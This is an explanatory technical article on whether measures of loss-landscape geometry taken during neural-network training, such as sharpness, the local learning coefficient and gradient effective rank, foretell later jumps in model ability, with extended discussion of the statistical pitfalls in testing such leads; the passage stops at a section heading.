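# Whether loss-landscape geometry during training predicts later changes in model behaviour

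## What is measured: the shape of the loss landscape and the behaviour of the model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for these weights. A loss function scores the network's output on data, and a lower score means a better fit. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a body of text. Gradient descent finds the direction in which a small change to the weights lowers the loss fastest, moves the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats this on new batches of examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

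The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a function of all the network's weights. With two weights, it could be drawn as a surface of hills and valleys. With millions, researchers can still measure its shape around the network's current weights, such as how steeply it curves, whether a ridge separates one place from another, and how many directions are flat. These measurements change during training, and so does what the network can do. For example, at some step it starts to add two-digit numbers correctly, or to follow a pattern set earlier in the text. The question is whether the changes in shape come before the changes in ability, and whether someone monitoring training could use them as a warning. Billa (2026) writes in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* that geometric changes that reliably came first "could provide a basis for monitoring or intervention".

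Almost all of this work starts from checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at given training steps. The most widely used public collection is *Pythia*, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released for this kind of study. It holds 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. All were trained on public text in the same order, one set on the full text collection and the other on a copy without near-duplicates. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps to step 143,000. The original suite has only one run for each size and text collection, so it cannot be used to measure how much a result depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs with new seeds at each of five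 sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights.

### Curvature and barriers

The first derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights form the gradient $g$. The second derivatives form a square matrix, the Hessian $H$, with one row and one column for every weight. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest of them, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$, is the sharpness. (Sharpness also limits the learning rate, or step size, at which plain gradient descent stays stable.)

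The smallest network in Billa's experiments has 405,000 weights, and its Hessian $H$ would have about 164 billion entries, so nobody writes out the full matrix. A program can multiply $H$ by a vector $v$ without forming $H$, because $Hv$ is the gradient of $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $v$ is held fixed. Automatic differentiation computes it with a few times as much work as an ordinary gradient. Lanczos iteration starts from a random vector, repeatedly applies this Hessian-vector product, and keeps each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After $k$ rounds it produces a small $k \times k$ matrix whose largest eigenvalue approximates the sharpness. Billa used five rounds for the small networks and twenty for Pythia.

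Even this is awkward for large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, note that the iteration can take hundreds of rounds, and that the fast attention code used to train language models usually lacks second derivatives. Most studies of sharpness have therefore used models with around 10 million weights. Their substitute, critical sharpness, needs no derivatives beyond those already used to compute the training update. One moves the weights along that update, doubling or halving the step size to find where the loss starts to rise, and divides 2 by that step size. This takes only five or six evaluations of the loss, and the team applied it to a model with 7 billion weights. Critical sharpness measures curvature in the direction of the update, which can be much lower than the largest curvature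 in any direction.

A loss barrier describes the ground between two sets of weights, $w_0$ and $w_1$. One walks along the straight line from one to the other and records the greatest height of the loss above the line joining the two end losses:

$$B(w_0,w_1)=\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-t)w_0+t\,w_1\big)-(1-t)L(w_0)-t\,L(w_1)\Big].$$

In practice, researchers evaluate the loss at about a dozen values of $t$. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. The end points may be two networks trained separately from the same starting weights, or neighbouring checkpoints of one run. Billa used the measure on neighbouring checkpoints.

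### How many directions the gradients fill

The gradient of the loss differs from one training example to another. To measure this variation, one computes the gradient for each of $N$ examples separately, subtracts their mean, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $G$ with $P$ columns, one per weight. The gradient covariance is $G^\top G/N$, another $P \times P$ matrix, which is too large to hold in memory for a large network. But the Gram matrix $GG^\top$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $G^\top G$ and is only $N \times N$. With 200 examples it is $200 \times 200$, whether the network has 405,000 weights or 85 million.

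The effective rank condenses the list of eigenvalues into one number. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them gives shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is $e$ raised to the entropy of those shares, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is $0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80$, and the effective rank is $e^{0.80} \approx 2.2$. It would be 3 if the three shares were equal and 1 if one direction had the entire share. A value of 2.2 therefore means that the gradients spread about as widely as if they filled a little over two directions equally.

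Small choices in how these measures are computed can affect the results. Billa's covariance measure covers only the first 50,000 weights of each network, so it over-represents the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and the early layers, which Billa lists as a limitation. Billa also reports a separate "gradient effective rank" but does not mention subtracting the mean when describing it. If the mean is not subtracted, the gradient component shared by all the examples counts as one large direction and lowers the effective rank.

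RankMe applies the same entropy formula to the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce when it processes an input. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *RankMe* for judging image models without labelled data, and they credit the formula to Roy and Vetterli (2007). One stacks the activations for many inputs into a matrix, takes its singular values $\sigma_k$, sets $p_k=\sigma_k/\sum_j\sigma_j$, and computes the effective rank as before. Since singular values are the square roots of the Gram matrix's eigenvalues, the two effective ranks are on different scales. If the Gram matrix's eigenvalue shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the effective rank is 2.2 by eigenvalues and 2.8 by singular values.

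RankMe is computed without a loss, derivatives or labels, so it does not measure the loss landscape. If it predicts later changes in behaviour as well as sharpness does, then predicting them does not require measuring the landscape.

### The local learning coefficient

Curvature does not capture every kind of flatness. For example, the losses $L=w_1^2$ and $L=w_1^2+w_2^4$ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but only the second loss rises along $w_2$, slowly at first. The local learning coefficient (LLC) distinguishes the two. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines it using the volume $V(\epsilon)$ of weights near a minimum $w^*$ whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ (up to a logarithmic factor), and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. It is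 $1/2$ for the first loss, $3/4$ for the second, and $d/2$ for an ordinary bowl with $d$ weights and positive curvature in every direction. A lower LLC means a more degenerate landscape, where the weights have more room to move without raising the loss much.

Nobody can compute that volume for a real network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w)-L_n(w^*)\Big].$$

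The estimate is the average loss of sampled nearby weights minus the loss at the checkpoint, multiplied by $n\beta$. Here $n$ is the number of data points and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training but adds random noise at every step and uses a spring of strength $\gamma$ to pull the weights back towards $w^*$. If the loss is barely higher at the sampled weights, the estimate is low. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, replace $n\beta$ with $m/\ln m$, where $m$ is the batch size. For their language models $m$ is 100 and the multiplier is 21.7, so an average rise in loss of 0.1 gives an estimate of 2.2. Running the estimator at every checkpoint of a model with about 3 million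 weights took them about 200 hours on one GPU.

Lau and colleagues recovered the true value in deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, where theory supplies it. No true value is available elsewhere, and they recommend comparing estimates only between models that share a setting. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) found that the estimate for the same trained model changed steadily with the logarithm of $\gamma$, which is a strong reason for that caution. Hoogland and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 300 for a one-layer language model and Billa set it to 10,000, so the heights of their curves are not comparable, though the shapes may be.

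The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, but a network in mid-training is usually not at one. If the samples move to nearby points with lower loss, the estimate can turn negative, which the true coefficient never is. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates stay stable if the samples are pulled strongly enough back towards the current weights, and they call the lack of a theoretical explanation an open problem. Until there is one, an LLC curve over training is probably best read as a consistent empirical probe of the landscape around the current weights, not as the quantity in the theorem.

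### Which data, and which scale of weights

A checkpoint has a separate loss landscape for each dataset used to evaluate the loss. Billa's networks learn 24 combinations of task and difficulty at once, in equal proportion. If each combination has equal weight in the loss, the Hessian of the whole mixture is the average of 24 Hessians, and one task's curvature can change several-fold while the average barely changes. A global measurement may therefore miss the change that matters for one ability. Kalra and colleagues deliberately measure the curvature of the original training loss while the model trains on something new. The LLC can be measured even more narrowly. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) perturbs the weights of one component at a time and evaluates the loss only on the closing brackets in strings of brackets.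 Because it divides by the total number of positions in the string, the frequency of closing brackets affects the size of the estimate.

Another problem is that rescaling a network's weights can change the measured shape of the loss landscape without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a network with two weights computes $abx$ and has loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=10,\ b=0.1$ compute the same function, and both have zero loss. The sharpness at such a minimum is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. The straight line between them crosses a loss barrier of 2.05. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) describes the general version for networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying each layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the function of such a network unchanged if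 the constants multiply to one. Transformers, the networks behind language models, allow similar offsetting changes between some of their weight matrices.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used rescaling to argue that a minimum can be made to look as sharp or as flat as one likes without changing the network's predictions. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) adds that rescaling changes the gradient too. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC itself does not change under any smooth, reversible change of variables that preserves the loss. However, the term that keeps the estimator's samples near the trained weights still measures distance in the raw weights, so the proof does not fully cover the estimate.

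Sharpness can still be useful within a single run, where nobody rescales the weights by hand. But training also makes weights grow and shrink, so a drift in sharpness may reflect only that change in scale, not what the network has learned. The times in the table are from Billa, for one checkpoint of the 405,000-weight network.

| Measure | What it needs | Rescaling that leaves the function unchanged | Time |
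|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | Loss, second derivatives | Changes it | about 1 s |
| Loss barrier | Loss at points between two sets of weights | Changes it | not given |
| Effective rank of gradient covariance | Gradients for separate examples or batches | Can change it | about 6 s |
| LLC | Loss and gradients at sampled weights | Leaves the true value alone; may shift the estimate | about 11 s |
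| RankMe | Activations only | No effect if a whole layer's activations grow by one factor | about 1 s |

### Dating a change in behaviour

The comparison also needs the training step at which the model's ability changed. A behavioural event is the first step at which a chosen performance measure crosses a threshold and stays there. Billa requires accuracy of at least 50 per cent at three consecutive checkpoints, so that a lucky fluctuation doesn't count. The lead is the step of the behavioural event minus the step of the geometric change. Neither step can be located more precisely than the checkpoint spacing, which is 1,000 steps over most of a Pythia run, so a lead of a few hundred steps there is not meaningful.

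The choice of performance measure shifts the date of a behavioural change much more than that. Suppose an answer is four tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability 0.8, independently. It produces the whole answer correctly with probability $0.8^4$, or 0.41, so under a 50 per cent threshold it has not yet learned the task. If the probability per token instead rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, one-token answers cross 50 per cent at step 5,000, four-token answers at about step 8,400, and ten-token answers at about step 9,300, although nothing sudden happens in the network at any of those steps. A geometric change at step 7,000 would therefore come after the behavioural change measured on one-token answers but before the one measured on four-token answers.

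*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this arithmetic central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear abruptly once language models reached a certain size. On multiplication and addition problems, the scores of GPT-3 family models jumped with size when only exactly correct answers counted, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The paper compared finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to a single model during training.

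An all-or-nothing score can create a jump in performance, but later work found that some jumps also appear under smooth scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level, whether it was measured by accuracy or by smooth scores such as the probability of the correct choice. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a small language model, reset its top layers at random in 80 different ways, and trained each copy further on the same mixture of data. On a multiple-choice exam, the copies fell into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.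 The split remained when performance was measured with a smooth loss.

Smooth and all-or-nothing scores mark different moments in training. In Billa's networks, the log-probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50 per cent, and at that point accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 per cent. Billa dates events by accuracy, arguing that a model that is nearly always wrong cannot yet do the task. That seems right if the concern is what a model can do, but it also lengthens every measured lead between a change in geometry and the later change in behaviour.

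Grokking also raises the question of whether to compute the score on training or test data. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but generalises to test examples only much later, so the choice of data determines which of these two events the score captures. The later rise in test accuracy is the one that calls for a warning, because the training loss has already been low for a long time and gives little sign of it.

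### Order, occurrence and timing

Saying that geometry "predicts" behaviour can mean that the geometric change comes first, that it indicates whether the behavioural change will happen, or that it indicates when. Suppose sharpness dips at step 300 in every run, and a certain skill appears anywhere between step 2,000 and step 50,000. The dip always comes first, and a statistical test of order may well confirm this, but almost anything that happens at step 300 would pass the same test. Showing that the dip predicts whether the skill will appear requires runs in which the skill never appears and the dip is missing or different. To show that it predicts when the skill will appear, the step or depth of the dip has to vary between runs, and the step at which the skill appears has to vary with it.

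## How to test whether one training series leads another

Measuring the landscape and the model's performance at every checkpoint gives two series for each run. We learn very little from correlating the raw series, even after shifting one against the other, because most quantities measured during training rise or fall for much of the run, and two such series correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

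### Why raw training curves correlate

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gave the classic example. Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95 over the 46 years. The ordinary significance test is misleading here because it treats each pair of values as an independent draw, whereas each year's figures are close to those of the year before. The test uses the standard error for 46 unrelated pairs, $1/\sqrt{46}$ or about 0.15, and so puts the odds against a coincidence at many millions to one.

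Yule explained the effect with two sine waves a quarter of a period apart. Their correlation is zero over a full period, but over a short piece each wave is nearly a straight line, rising or falling, so the correlation is close to +1 or −1. With longer pieces the extremes shrink, but the values furthest from zero are still the most common. A training run is rather like one of these short pieces, since the loss falls and accuracy rises until the run ends.

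Two unrelated series can appear related even if neither has a steady trend. This can happen with random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random step. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks with 50 points each and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. A test that should give false positives 5 per cent of the time gave them in 76 per cent of the pairs. They estimated that a researcher would need a t-statistic of 11.2, rather than the usual 2 or so, to keep false positives at 5 per cent. When they used the changes from one point to the next, the false positive rate fell to 8 per cent.

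These changes, $\Delta x_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$, are the first-differenced series. Differencing turns a straight-line trend into a constant, which subtracting the mean removes, and turns a random walk back into its independent steps. Granger and Newbold cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money supply whose corrected $R^2$ fell from 0.99 on the levels to −0.03 on the changes.

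They also warn that differencing is not "a universal sure-fire solution", and the warning applies to training curves. Yule found that nonsense correlations are worst when each change in a series resembles the one before it, so that a rising curve keeps rising. An S-shaped learning curve behaves this way. Its differences form a smooth hump, and two smooth humps can line up by chance much as two trends can.

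Differencing also doesn't remove the effects of anything that speeds up or slows down the whole network at once, such as the learning-rate schedule. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* followed 144 components of a Pythia model over 154 checkpoints. It compared changes in the curvature around each component's weights with changes in how much the model's predictions depended on that component. Between neighbouring checkpoints, these changes had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, though this was largely due to a trend shared across the whole model.

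### The cross-correlation function of the changes

Call the geometric series $g$ and the behavioural series $b$. The cross-correlation function (CCF) of their first differences is, for a lag of $k \ge 0$ checkpoints,

$$r(k)=\frac{\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N-k}\big(\Delta g_t-\overline{\Delta g}\big)\big(\Delta b_{t+k}-\overline{\Delta b}\big)}{s_g\,s_b},$$

where $N$ is the number of differences, the bars denote means, and $s_g$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations. At $k=3$ the formula pairs each geometric change with the behavioural change three checkpoints later. For negative lags the two series swap places. One computes $r(k)$ for a range of lags and looks for the largest absolute value, because a geometric measure may fall as performance rises.

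With this formula, a peak at a positive lag means that the geometry changed first, and "positive lag" has that meaning from here on. The literature has no standard convention. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, uses the same one as here, but Billa uses the opposite, so a reader comparing the two papers has to flip the sign in one of them.

The estimate divides by $N$, but only $N-k$ pairs are left at lag $k$, so it shrinks as the lag grows. At lag 20, it shrinks by about 10 per cent with 205 differences and by 40 per cent with 50. This also moves the peak towards short lags. Welsh studied this problem in astronomical data in *On the Reliability of Cross Correlation Function Lag Determinations*, and rejects dividing by $N-k$ instead because that can give correlations above 1 and amplifies noise at long lags.

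Slow trends in a short record also make the estimated delay unreliable, even when the measurements are frequent and free of noise. In one galaxy, the measured delay ranged from about 9 to 23 days over eight years. Welsh's simulations show that estimates can vary in this way without any change in the galaxy. Removing the slow trends before computing the cross-correlation function (CCF) improved the estimates considerably, which is another argument for differencing.

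### How high a peak chance can produce

A run with 206 checkpoints has 205 differences. If they are independent of one another, the correlation between two unrelated series has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{205}$, or 0.07, and a peak of 0.3 looks overwhelming. But each change usually resembles the one before it. Let $a$ and $c$ be the lag-one autocorrelations of the two differenced series, that is, the correlation of each series with itself one checkpoint earlier. If the resemblance fades geometrically at longer distances, the standard error becomes

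$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1+ac}{1-ac}},$$

a formula that Granger and Newbold take from Kendall. For $a=c=0.8$, the second fraction is $1.64/0.36\approx4.6$, and the standard error rises to 0.15. The table gives the result for other values, with 205 differences and the same autocorrelation in both series.

| Lag-one autocorrelation | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent differences | A peak of 0.3, in standard errors |
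|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 205 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 123 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 45 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 11 | 1.0 |

At an autocorrelation of 0.8, then, Billa's threshold of 0.3 is only two standard errors. Billa also searches 20 lags in each direction and takes the largest of the 41 values. By a rough calculation for that autocorrelation, at least one value would pass two standard errors in about a third of unrelated pairs, well above 5 per cent. The figure would be about 85 per cent if the values were independent, but neighbouring values of a CCF are strongly correlated, as Welsh points out.

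*Estimation of error on the cross-correlation, phase and time lag* (2010) recommends a stricter threshold of three standard errors, or 0.45 in this example, for searches over many lags. It also warns against using the peak's width as the lag's uncertainty, because the width mostly reflects how smooth the two series are. Two very smooth curves give a broad peak even if one is an exact delayed copy of the other.

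Geometry can also appear to lead by chance. If the cross-correlation peak were equally likely to fall at any lag from −20 to +20, geometry would appear to lead in 49 per cent of cases, because 20 of the 41 lags are positive. A geometric measure that leads in about half of the tasks therefore does no better than an unrelated series would.

### One transition is one observation

Suppose a geometric measure follows the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-(t-100)/5})$, where $t$ counts checkpoints, and accuracy follows the same curve centred at checkpoint 110. Each series is flat, rises over about 20 checkpoints, and is flat again. The differences between successive checkpoints form two identical humps, one for each series, ten checkpoints apart. Computed from 205 differences, the cross-correlation is about 0.6 at lag 0 and almost exactly 1 at lag +10.

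The correlation peak would be just as high if the two curves were unrelated. Any quantity that moved from one level to another around checkpoint 100 would appear to lead this accuracy by ten checkpoints. The correlation measures how similar the two humps are in shape, and most learning curves have humps of similar shape. The standard error in the table doesn't rule out a spurious peak, because the lag-one autocorrelation of these differences is above 0.99 and a series that moves once and then stops doesn't fit the formula's assumptions.

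A run with one transition in each series provides one observation of which came first, however many checkpoints it has. Saving more checkpoints only locates the two transitions more precisely. More evidence about their order has to come from more runs. If the order in each run were a coin toss, geometry would come first in all of five runs with probability 1 in 32, and in all of ten runs with probability 1 in 1,024. Several tasks learned within one run provide less evidence than the same number of separate runs, because they share a seed, a learning-rate schedule and most of the network's weights.

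The cross-correlation function (CCF) works better when both series fluctuate many times within a run. If sharpness rises and falls thirty times, and performance changes five checkpoints after each movement, a single run contains about thirty observations of the relationship. Some measures of unstable training may fluctuate this way, but skill acquisition usually doesn't.

### Correcting for autocorrelation and trends

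Prewhitening removes the autocorrelation from the geometric series by fitting a model that predicts each geometric change from earlier ones and keeping only the model's errors. With an autocorrelation of 0.8, the filtered series is roughly $\Delta g_t - 0.8\,\Delta g_{t-1}$. One then applies the same filter to the behavioural series and computes the CCF of the two filtered series. Since the filtered geometric series is no longer autocorrelated, the product $ac$ is zero and the standard error returns to 0.07, even if the behavioural series is still autocorrelated.

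The method assumes that the geometric series does not depend on past behaviour. *Identifying Transfer Function Models*, part of the manual for the SAS statistics package, advises filtering both series when there is such feedback. Training nearly always involves feedback because the gradient comes from the loss, so the model's performance at one checkpoint affects how the weights, and therefore the geometry, change next.

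*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, which concerns brain-imaging data, gives further reasons for caution about prewhitening. Prewhitening needs an accurate estimate of the autocorrelation, changes what the correlation refers to, and mixes distant time points into each value. The paper instead leaves the series unchanged and corrects the standard error, as the third column of the table does in a simple way. Neither approach works for a run with a single transition. A filter fitted to both long flat stretches and one hump describes neither well.

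A Granger test takes the question of prediction more literally. It fits the regression

$$b_t=\alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{p}c_i\,b_{t-i}+\sum_{i=1}^{p}d_i\,g_{t-i}+e_t$$

and checks whether the coefficients $d_i$ are jointly different from zero, that is, whether past geometry improves a forecast that already uses past behaviour. This is a real advantage over the CCF, since a geometric measure that merely repeats what the accuracy curve already contains should fail. The test can also run in the opposite direction, with geometry as the thing to forecast.

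The answer can depend heavily on the window size, as Xu's results show. Xu stacks the weight changes between successive checkpoints, 200 steps apart, into a matrix and uses its singular values to measure how clearly a few directions of movement stand out from the noise. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, Xu tested whether this measure helps to forecast the loss on held-out text, and whether the loss helps to forecast the measure. With 10 weight changes in each window, the loss was by far the better predictor ($p \approx 2\times10^{-12}$, against 0.046 for the geometric measure). With 20, the geometric measure helped to forecast the loss ($p=0.002$), and the reverse test was no longer significant ($p=0.093$). With 30, both tests were significant.

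Xu advises caution with these p-values, which come from about 50 checkpoints. Another reason for caution is that the training text changed partway through the run, which disturbed both series. When two series respond to a shared disturbance, a Granger test finds that the one that responds first predicts the other. The same would happen if a drop in the learning rate affected sharpness immediately and accuracy a little later. The standard phrase for a positive result is that one series "Granger-causes" the other, but this means only that the first series improved the forecast of the second.

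Another common step is to fit a smooth curve to each series and subtract it. Xu subtracts a cubic polynomial before computing the CCF. This can work well if the series consists of a slow drift plus faster fluctuations. But a cubic can't closely follow an S-shaped rise, so subtracting it leaves a wave around the transition. If both series have an S-shaped rise, the leftover waves are similar and therefore correlate.

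It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the fitted trend was appropriate. *Trends versus random walks time series analysis* (1988) analysed the effects of fitting a fixed trend to a series that is actually a random walk. The standard F-tests did not adequately distinguish a trend from a random walk. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which checks whether each residual resembles the one before it, was more useful.

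Measuring correlations over short windows of the run brings back Yule's problem. Xu correlates the geometric measure with the loss in sliding windows of seven checkpoints, and finds values near −0.95 late in pretraining, between 0.70 and 0.90 after the change of text, and negative values again once the model overfits. Xu may be right that these reversals reflect different phases of learning, but correlations between short pieces of two unrelated sine waves would also swing between strongly positive and strongly negative. With seven points, the standard error of the correlation is 0.38 even if the points are independent.

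### Comparing dates and building a chance level

If a run with one transition is one observation, it seems more honest to reduce each run to one number, the lead of one series over the other, and compare these leads across runs. This makes the sample size clear, and researchers can also use the dates to test timing.

The weak point of the comparison is the rule for dating each change. Two identical S-shaped curves of the kind above, with the same centre, have no lead between them. Each passes 10 per cent of its rise 11 checkpoints before it passes 50 per cent. If we date the geometric change from its first visible movement, at about 10 per cent, and the skill from 50 per cent accuracy, the geometry will appear to lead by 11 checkpoints. Using the same fraction of the rise for both series avoids this error. Choosing the rule on some runs and testing it on others guards against picking a rule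 because it gives long leads.

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of the resulting lead by resampling the data with replacement and repeating the analysis on each sample. Resampling single checkpoints would destroy the autocorrelation, so a block bootstrap resamples stretches of consecutive checkpoints. For a CCF peak, one draws the same blocks from both series. The blocks have to be longer than the stretch over which changes are autocorrelated, which leaves few blocks to draw from.

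Splitting 205 differences into blocks of about 20 gives ten blocks. If one block contains the whole transition, a resample of ten blocks omits it 35 per cent of the time ($0.9^{10}$), and other resamples contain it two or three times, so neither kind resembles a training run. Resampling entire runs makes more sense, but it needs a fair number of them, since five runs allow only 126 different resamples.

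Surrogate series are another way to estimate the chance level. They are artificial series that share the relevant features of the real ones but have no connection with each other. Each pair goes through the whole procedure, including the search for the largest correlation across 41 lags. If 30 per cent of the surrogate pairs have a peak above 0.3, real pairs need to exceed 0.3 more than 30 per cent of the time to beat chance. Because the surrogates go through the same search, this rate already accounts for the many overlapping lags.

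The result depends on how one makes the surrogates. A widely used method decomposes a series into waves, shuffles their starting points, and adds them together again. This preserves the autocorrelation but spreads a single hump across the whole run, so the surrogates look like noise rather than learning curves. Comparing a real transition with these surrogates can make an ordinary coincidence look rare.

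A simpler test for training runs is to pair the geometry of one run with the behaviour of another. This keeps the real shape of every series and removes only the link within a run. *PolyPythias* has ten seeds at each model size, counting the original Pythia run, which give ten true pairs and 90 mismatched ones. If geometry leads behaviour by about the same amount in the mismatched pairs as in the true ones, the lead reflects the usual timetable of training and contains no information about the particular run. A dip that comes at step 300 in every run would fail this test. However, the test cannot detect a real link when every run follows the same timetable.

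### Spacing, lag windows and data from later in the run

The lags so far are counted in checkpoints, which are often unevenly spaced. Billa's small models have a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000, and every 2,000 after that. A lag of 20 checkpoints is therefore 2,000 steps early in training, 10,000 in the middle and 40,000 near the end, and a CCF over the whole run averages over these different lags.

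Uneven spacing also distorts the differences between successive checkpoints. If a measure changes at a steady speed, its difference grows fivefold when the gap between checkpoints goes from 100 to 500 steps. Both series show this jump at the same checkpoint, which adds correlation at lag 0 and makes geometry and behaviour appear to change at the same time. Dividing each difference by the number of steps it covers removes the jump, but a lag of one checkpoint still spans different numbers of steps, so analysing each evenly spaced stretch separately is safer.

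The range of lags also limits which leads the test can find. If the two S-shaped curves are 50 checkpoints apart, their humps barely overlap within 20 lags either way. No value of the CCF comes near 0.3, and the test finds no relationship, even if the geometric change perfectly predicts the behavioural one. With real, noisy data, the test may instead pick up a chance peak in the window. Widening the window adds more lags to search and leaves fewer pairs at the longest ones. With 205 differences, dividing by $N$ rather than by the number of pairs shrinks the correlation at lag 50 by about a quarter. When leads may be long, comparing dates is the better method.

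When a geometric measure is meant to give advance warning, the most serious mistake is to use values that already contain information from later in the run. Interpolating between checkpoints can produce such values. Suppose a measure jumps at step 2,900 and the checkpoints are at steps 2,000 and 3,000. A straight line between them would show the measure halfway up at step 2,500, 400 steps before the jump. Billa fills the gaps between Pythia's unevenly spaced checkpoints with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that also uses data from both sides of each gap. As a sensible check, Billa repeated the analysis on the evenly spaced checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards and reports that the results did not change qualitatively.

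Centred smoothing can create a false lead. A centred moving average over 11 checkpoints starts to change five checkpoints before a sudden jump in the data. If researchers smooth only the geometric series and date its change by the first movement, the change will appear five checkpoints too early.

When a measure is computed over a window of training, each value has to be assigned to a step. Xu's definition labels a window by its first weight change, so a window of 10 includes changes up to 2,000 steps after its label, and a window of 30 up to 6,000. In the GPT-2 model, the peak of the CCF moved from −1 to +2 checkpoints as the window grew from 10 to 30, and Xu concludes that longer windows turn the measure into a leading indicator. If the correlations use the same labels as the definition, leakage from later steps would by itself push the peak in that direction. Labelling each window by its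 last weight change would settle whether leakage explains the lead. This would, if anything, delay the geometric series, so a lead that remained would be much more convincing.

Some leaks are harder to spot because they come from a step that uses the whole run, such as fitting a polynomial trend to all checkpoints. Principal component analysis of the weights has the same problem. It finds the directions along which the weights moved most during the run, so an early checkpoint's position along those directions depends on where the run finished. Similarly, one can identify the lowest point of a curve only after the curve has risen again, and the halfway point of a rise only after the top is known. These methods are acceptable for describing a finished run. To test whether a measure could have served as a warning, one has to recompute it at each checkpoint, along with any trend, directions or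 thresholds it uses, from only the data up to that point.

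## Five geometric measures compared on eight tasks

Billa's 2026 study is unusual in following five measures through the same training runs: sharpness, the effective rank of the gradient covariance, the LLC, RankMe, and a second effective rank of the gradients, which the February versions of the paper call the Fisher effective rank. This makes it possible to compare which measure moves first, but the answer differs between versions of the paper. In the February versions, the curvature of the loss was a poor precursor, while in a later version it has a perfect score on hard tasks.

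### The tasks and the networks

Billa trained small transformers from scratch on eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. A program generated the examples during training, each a short string of characters consisting of a task name, an input, an equals sign and an answer. The February versions cover five network sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million weights, which gives 120 combinations of task, level and size. The later version adds a network of 151 million weights, bringing the total to 144.

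In every run, the learning rate rises to its peak during the first 1,000 steps (warm-up), then falls to zero along a cosine curve. The three smallest networks train for 100,000 steps and the next two for 200,000. The table uses the February data and gives the step at which the behavioural event (sustained 50 per cent accuracy) occurs at the hardest level.

| Task | Hardest level | 405,000 weights | 85 million weights |
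|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 8 digits | 800 | 600 |
| Reversing | 8 digits | 700 | 600 |
| Comparing | Two 3-digit numbers | 300 | 100 |
| Parity | 8 binary digits | 1,000 | 300 |
| Sorting | 8 digits | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| Addition | Two 3-digit numbers | 19,500 | 11,000 |
| Remainders | Division by 13, 17, 19 or 23 | 16,000 | 6,100 |
| Multiplication | Two 2-digit numbers | never | 39,000 |

Billa calls the first five tasks easy and the last three hard, based on when the networks learned them rather than on a prior measure of difficulty. Sorting looks harder than copying, but it counts as easy because the networks learned it early. So "geometry leads on hard tasks" partly means that geometry leads on the tasks the networks learned late.

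### Two versions and two answers

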